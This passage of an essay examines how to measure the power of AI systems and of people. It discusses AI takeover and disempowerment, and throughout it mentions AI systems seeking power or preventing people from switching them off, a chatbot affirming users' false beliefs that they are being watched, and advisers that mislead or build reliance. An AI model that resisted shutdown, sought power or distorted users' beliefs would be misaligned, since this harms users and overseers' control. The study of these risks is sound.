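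He does find that a system with random desires would tend to choose actions that leave it more choices later. Suppose it can take today's prize or wait and choose from four others. Today's prize has only a one-in-five chance of being its favourite, so it will probably wait. But keeping choices open can be different from staying alive. In another of his examples, a system can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If the system can commit to a plan in advance, it will probably play, because more of the available plans begin with playing.

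### Why no complete ranking predicts choice

Each of Tarsney's four relations leaves many pairs of positions unranked. A numerical measure, like the weighted sum used for human power, would rank every pair, but Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can reliably predict what agents will choose unless we assume more about their goals.

His proof works for any number of outcomes, provided there are at least three. With three, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with a chance of 1/2 each. The other position lets it give any one outcome a chance of 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each.

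Consider an agent that values two of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0. It is certain to get an outcome it likes if it rules out the third, but its chance is 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 if it favours one of the two good outcomes. Another agent values only one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0. Its chance of getting the outcome it likes is 1/2 if it rules out one of the bad ones and 3/5 if it favours the good one.

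| Agent | Rule one out | Favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Content with two outcomes | 1 | 4/5 |
| Content with one outcome | 1/2 | 3/5 |

Relabelling the outcomes doesn't change these figures, because each agent can choose which outcome to rule out or favour. If nearly all agents are content with two outcomes, nearly all will choose to rule out an outcome, and if nearly all are content with only one, nearly all will choose to favour it. Both kinds of population fit Tarsney's assumptions about our ignorance. A complete ranking has to put one position first or treat the two as equal, and either way its prediction will be wrong for some of the populations we can't exclude.

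One measure he considers is the highest probability an agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over every possible set. In this example, the score is about 0.69 for ruling out and 0.65 for favouring. The average gives equal weight to securing a particular outcome and to securing one of a particular pair. But an agent that is satisfied by only one outcome has no use for the second ability, so it will choose the position with the lower score.

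The agents' values need not be so extreme. Suppose an agent values its best outcome at 1, its middle outcome at m and its worst at 0. Ruling out the worst gives it an expected value of (1 + m)/2, and favouring the best gives it 3/5 + m/5. The first is larger when m is above 1/3. If m is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, two thirds of agents will rule out their worst outcome, but this prediction depends on the assumption about m.

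Even if we treat all outcomes alike, we still need to know how much more the agent values some outcomes than others. A system whose goals make most outcomes acceptable will mainly aim to prevent a few disasters, while one whose goals make only a few outcomes acceptable will aim to make those more likely. Turner and colleagues' average avoids the need to know these differences by specifying a distribution of goals, but a different distribution could reverse the ranking.

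### Near-absolute power

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can also produce any lottery, by choosing at random between outcomes. Its range therefore includes every other agent's, so the gaps in the ranking don't matter. In the example, absolute power would let both agents get 1. The agent that is content with two outcomes would gain nothing, because it could already get 1 by ruling out the third, but the agent that is content with only one would go from 3/5 to 1.

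Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose an agent can give any outcome it chooses a 95 per cent chance, with the rest split equally between the other two. The agent that is content with one outcome gets 0.95. The agent that is content with two gets 0.975, slightly less than it could get by ruling out the third. More generally, if an agent's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0, this kind of power always gives it at least 0.95, so it will prefer such power to any alternative worth less than that.

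How willing an agent would be to try for absolute power depends on what it could get without trying. Suppose that absolute power is worth 1 to the agent and that failure would leave it with its worst outcome, worth 0. If it could get 3/5 without trying, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. If it could get only 1/100, a 2 per cent chance is enough. Tarsney concludes that his results will be more useful for predicting the behaviour of AI systems that have a good chance of near-absolute power. The results may be of little use in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for near-absolute power and trying to gain power is risky.

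Someone can have absolute power in this sense without disadvantaging anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the toppings. If they wanted different toppings and refused to defer, one friend could have that power only if the others couldn't prevent it.

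Thorstad adds that a system could seek this kind of power to benefit humanity or save the whales. It would have the same power if it wanted to cover the planet with solar panels, but the consequences for people would be very different. The philosopher Adam Bales has argued that even human disempowerment could fall well short of catastrophe.

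## Judging an AI system's power by its effects on human interests

Suppose a city uses one AI system to run a data centre and set the chlorine level in the drinking water. The system's only final goal is to prove theorems. If we weight outcomes by that goal, nearly all of its power comes from controlling the data centre, because only the computers help it prove theorems. If we instead weight outcomes by their effects on people's interests, as Lukes does for the two judges, nearly all of its power comes from controlling the water, since the wrong chlorine level could make a million residents ill.

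The same change can also count as a gain in power under one of these weightings and a loss under another. If the city takes away the system's control of the water and gives it a second data centre, the system becomes more powerful judged by its own goal and much less powerful judged by the residents' interests.

The system's goal better predicts what it will do, but an engineer deciding where to install a manual override should consider the effects on residents. The wrong dose would make them just as ill whether a faulty sensor caused it or the system had the goal of poisoning them.

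Human interests are also a better guide to accountability than the system's own preferences. We can blame the officials who put an AI system in charge of the water supply, even if we can't blame the system itself. Their responsibility depends on what the system could do to the residents, and a preference for theorems on the system's part doesn't reduce it.

But a system's danger depends on how likely it is to cause harm as well as on its power. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that the system makes all one million residents ill, which is an average of 10 people a year. Another system controls the chlorine in a swimming pool with 1,000 regular users and has a 1 in 20 chance each year of making them all ill, which is an average of 50 people a year. The pool's system has far less power but is more dangerous. Estimating these chances may well require knowing what each system is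 trying to achieve, so a full assessment of danger uses both weightings.

### Bales's three forms of disempowerment

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power to AI systems:

- *Domination* is being subject to someone else's illegitimate power over you.
- *Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a good life from day to day, for example by getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things you find meaningful.
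- *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Domination mainly threatens people's interest in not being at someone else's mercy. Power over people doesn't always threaten this interest. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train, but with their consent and for their benefit. He mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but suggests it matters whether the powerful party could act against people's interests or ignore them. So we need some view of people's interests even to decide whether an AI system dominates them.

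Incapacitation threatens more familiar interests, such as health and companionship, and it can happen without domination. For example, if AI systems bought most of the world's farmland, people could go hungry even though no system had told anyone what to do.

Disenfranchisement can happen without either of the others. Bales imagines that people keep control of most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a vast civilisation. People would then have no say in most of what civilisation does.

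These systems would be enormously powerful if judged by goals that require a lot of resources. Judged by human interests, their power depends on which of Lukes's three conceptions of interests we use. If interests are preferences, the rest of the galaxy has little weight as long as few people care what happens there. If interests are the conditions people need to live well, it also has little weight, since the Earth already provides them. But if a worthwhile life includes having a share in humanity's largest projects, people have lost something important. Bales finds it hard to separate whether this would be disempowerment from whether it would be bad, as we should expect if judgements of overall power depend on values.

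### Whether AI systems can gain power without people losing it

A simple argument for expecting disempowerment uses "power" in two different senses. The argument is that whenever one party gains power, another loses it, so if AI systems gain power, people will probably lose it. Bales replies that the first claim is true of domination but not of "power to". A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more than before, but the people she cures will also be able to do more. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power, such as Carlsmith's, are about "power to".

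Bales thinks there are better arguments. One is that AI systems might want power over people to use human labour or prevent people from switching them off. But this argument applies only to systems strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Bales calls this the Goldilocks zone, and says it might not exist. Even a system in this zone might do better by paying people than by forcing them, because people would fight back against force, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

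The other argument also covers systems that have nothing to gain or fear from people. To increase their power to do things, such systems might take land, energy or minerals that people need. How much they would take depends on their goals. A system whose only goal is to give good advice about one share sale in the next minute needs very little, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, could always use more. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain a lot of power and won't care whether people flourish. He concludes that radical disempowerment would be fairly likely if these systems were also far more capable than people and had unlimited ambitions, but he considers the case for expecting such systems speculative.

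Under Lukes's way of weighting outcomes, an AI system can gain power over people by being good for them. Suppose a hospital's doctors correctly diagnose 70 of every 100 patients on their own and 90 with an AI system's help. If the worst the system can do is stop helping, it has power over the diagnosis of 20 patients in every 100. Ten years later, the doctors are out of practice and could diagnose only 40 correctly without the system. It now has power over the diagnosis of 50 patients in every 100, although it still helps the doctors diagnose 90 correctly. The patients are still better off than they were before the hospital had the system, but they depend on it much more than they did at first.

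### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. If AI systems do most of the work, these institutions will have less reason to give people what they want. Companies that keep people in charge may also lose out to competitors that don't.

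Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment, which resembles Bales's disenfranchisement, would occur if an economy grew from 100 to 2,000 units while people's spending grew from 70 to 140. People could buy twice as much as before, but their share of the economy would have fallen from 70 to 7 per cent. In absolute disempowerment, which is closer to incapacitation, people can't meet even their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

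Governments could tax AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that no longer depended on its citizens' taxes would have less reason to listen to them, as happens in some states that live on other sources of revenue. This seems a serious risk, but elections might still protect people, because a government that could lose the next election has a reason to please voters, whoever pays the taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect that votes would also matter less as AI systems drafted and carried out laws that people found hard to understand or criticise.

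Gradual disempowerment would be easy to miss if we measured the power of AI systems one at a time. If ten thousand companies each let a different system decide whom to hire, no single system would have much power, but job seekers might find that no human could give them a job. Lukes's example of a city without affordable homes is similar, since nobody needs to intend the result. It may therefore be better to measure how much power people have and whether it is falling.

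### When AI systems change what people want

An AI system that changes what people want can distort weights based on their preferences, just as the steel plant's owner did by persuading residents that the smoke was harmless. Bales notes that AI systems could influence civilisation by shaping people's preferences and beliefs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture both reflects and shapes what people want. AI systems that write much of what people read, and keep many of them company, could strongly affect what they want.

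In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of unhealthy influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of beliefs, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. For example, some users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were watching them, and the chatbot told them they were right. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

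They then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They gave a thumbs up less often than average to conversations in which they had made judgements or taken actions that didn't fit their own values, and they often expressed regret in these conversations.

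A researcher who took importance weights from these ratings would treat some losses as gains. If a user is delighted to be told that their neighbours really are spying on them, the ratings will show a benefit. But if people's interests include understanding their own situation, the conversation harmed the user. Sharma and colleagues avoid relying on passing preferences by asking whether people's judgements and actions fit their deeper values. This approach is close to Lukes's third conception of interests.

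The ratings are weak evidence about what users prefer, because each applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply. The people who leave ratings may also be unusual. Sharma and colleagues measured what happened, or might have happened, to users rather than what users were able to do. They note that someone can send a message that doesn't reflect their values and still be able to write a better one. Their results therefore show that chatbots can influence some people, but not how much power those people have lost.

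### Measuring the power people have left

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of human power that an AI system could try to increase. For each goal a person might have, they estimate C, the person's chance of achieving it, with a reduction for delay. The person's power, in bits, is:

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + …)

The exponent need not be 2, but it must be above 1 so that reliable abilities count for more than unreliable ones. Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of eight goals they choose has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power.

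The measure gives every goal the same weight. Suppose one of the eight goals is visiting your children. If you can no longer visit them but can watch two new television channels, you can achieve nine goals, and your power rises to about 3.17 bits. Heitzig and Potham chose equal weights because they don't want an AI system to have to guess what people really want. They add that the system could instead learn which goals people are likely to have and weight them accordingly. That would solve the problem in this example, but it would bring back the problem that the system can change people's preferences.

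Although they don't weight goals, Heitzig and Potham do give more weight to people with less power. In the simplest version, the power of a group is:

P = −log₂(2^−I₁ + 2^−I₂ + …)

P is 1 if two people have 2 bits each, but about −0.09 if one has 4 bits and the other has none, although the total is the same. An AI system that tried to increase P would therefore usually help the weaker person first. But Heitzig and Potham admit that it might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if this helped them achieve more of their goals, so a high P doesn't guarantee that people understand their own situation.

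Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures a person's power by what they can be sure of getting, whatever an AI adviser tells them. In his model, the adviser can only talk, but people come to rely on it. If ε is the share of decisions in which a person follows the advice, then after each round:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose your own choices always give you an outcome worth 1, and the worst possible advice would give you one worth 0. If you follow the advice 20 per cent of the time, you can be sure of an average of 0.8. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02, your reliance rises to 27.6 per cent after one round and levels off at about 83 per cent. You can then be sure of only about 0.17, even if the advice has been excellent so far.

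Oberman calls the equation a caricature, but his model shows why we need both kinds of weights. To predict whether the adviser will build reliance, we need to know what it is trying to maximise. In one example, an adviser that seeks users' approval does best by never building reliance if sessions last fifteen rounds, but by building it if they last sixteen. Oberman measures the person's loss by what that person valued at the start.

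Fixing the weights at the start prevents the adviser from making the loss look smaller by changing what the person wants. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. If a smoker decides to quit after talking to an AI system, her original desire to smoke is a poor measure of whether she has lost anything. Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest simpler indicators for whole societies, such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of popular culture that people create, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These would be easier to track than anyone's guaranteed outcomes, but they also depend on judgements of importance, such as which corporate decisions count as major. Dahl had to make a similar judgement when he decided which issues in New Haven were key.

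### Severe harms and completed tasks

AI companies already weight outcomes by importance when they decide which capabilities need special precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on capabilities that create new risks of "severe harm". According to Fortune (2025), the dangers it covers include models that help someone make a biological weapon, assist hackers, or improve themselves and escape human control. OpenAI (2026) still treats the framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for legal rules in California, New York and the European Union.

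OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risks that include a model's contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. This works like a weight that is zero up to a certain level of harm and positive above it. A thousand incidents that each kill one person would not meet the threshold. Harm from a chatbot's influence is often spread out in this way. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs, but each would be a separate event.

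Many benchmarks, by contrast, give a model a set of tasks and report the percentage it completes. Suppose one model can complete 900 of 1,000 programming tasks, and all 900 are harmless. Another can complete only 600, but one of these is breaking into the computers that control a power grid. The first model scores higher on the benchmark, but the second would raise much more concern under a safety framework. Judge A and Judge B differed in the same way, since one could pass more sentences and the other could pass a death sentence. Counting tasks is a reasonable way to choose a programming assistant, but a poor way to decide which model needs tighter security.

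The frameworks and benchmarks, however, rate capability rather than power. Capability is what a model can do when someone gives it a task and the tools to attempt it. The model that can break into a power grid has little power while it runs on a computer with no outside connection. It would have much more if a company gave it internet access and left it unsupervised, and less if the grid's operators then improved their defences. Some of the power may also belong to other people. If a model helps a terrorist make a weapon, its capability adds to the terrorist's power, whether or not the model could have done anything alone.

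### An AI system's own interests

Lukes counts the powerful agent's own interests as well as other people's, but it is unclear whether an AI system has interests. Having a goal doesn't show that it does, because a chess program can aim at checkmate without anything being good or bad for it. Bales discusses the view that nothing can really care about its goals unless it has a body and a place in a social world. He thinks future systems might care in this sense, but could seek power even if they didn't. We can therefore use a system's goals to predict its behaviour without deciding whether it has interests.

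If we want to include interests that may not exist, we could weight them by the probability that they exist. Suppose System A can secure outcomes worth 60 to people and 30 to itself, if it has interests, while System B can secure 80 for people and nothing for itself. If p is the probability that A has interests, A's expected total is 60 + 30p, so A has more overall power than B only if p is above two thirds. But if A runs as a thousand copies, each with separate interests worth 30, its total becomes 60 + 30,000p, and it overtakes B once p exceeds 1 in 1,500. The ranking would then depend mostly on how we count AI systems, which Bales also regards as unclear.

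Most comparisons don't require us to settle this. Residents who want to know what the water system could do to them have no reason to count its possible interests. Those interests matter more when we evaluate a whole society. Bales suggests that if AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have most of the influence. He adds that this wouldn't make it desirable to create such a society.

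If AI systems have interests, we would also have to revise our estimates of human power. A company that can delete or retrain a million copies of a system could then have immense power over those copies. If the copies have no interests, this ability gives the company little power over anyone's interests, apart from the effects on users.
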